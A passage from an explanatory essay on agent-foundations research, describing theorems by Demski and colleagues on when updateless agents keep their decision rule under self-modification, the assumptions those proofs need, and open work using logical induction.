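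They don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single choice never has to trust its later decisions, and no realistic agent could work out every response in advance. They prove a second result for Dai's original version of the theory, in which the agent chooses one action at a time. It knows what rule it will follow later but not which action that rule will produce. The proof needs several further assumptions. One is that each self-modification changes the agent's response to just one observation. Another is that the agent's estimate of how good its best choice will be is at least as high as if it already knew that choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption by allowing the estimate to fall short,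 as long as the shortfall disappears on average while the agent keeps learning.

In both results, the standard for judging self-modification is the agent's own prior. An agent that gives Lizard World a heavy weight could satisfy every assumption, and it too would keep its rule. The theorems therefore support the critic's claim that updateless agents can be stable, but they give no reason to trust the weights such an agent preserves.

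The theorems also don't yet cover agents that are still working out the consequences of what they believe. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving those probabilities with more time to think. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them would be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated on its later calculations whenever that helps, much as the person watching the practice tosses does. This requires defining what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. They have a partial construction, based on unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, and conjecture that some further conditions on the agent's beliefs would be enough for a theorem.
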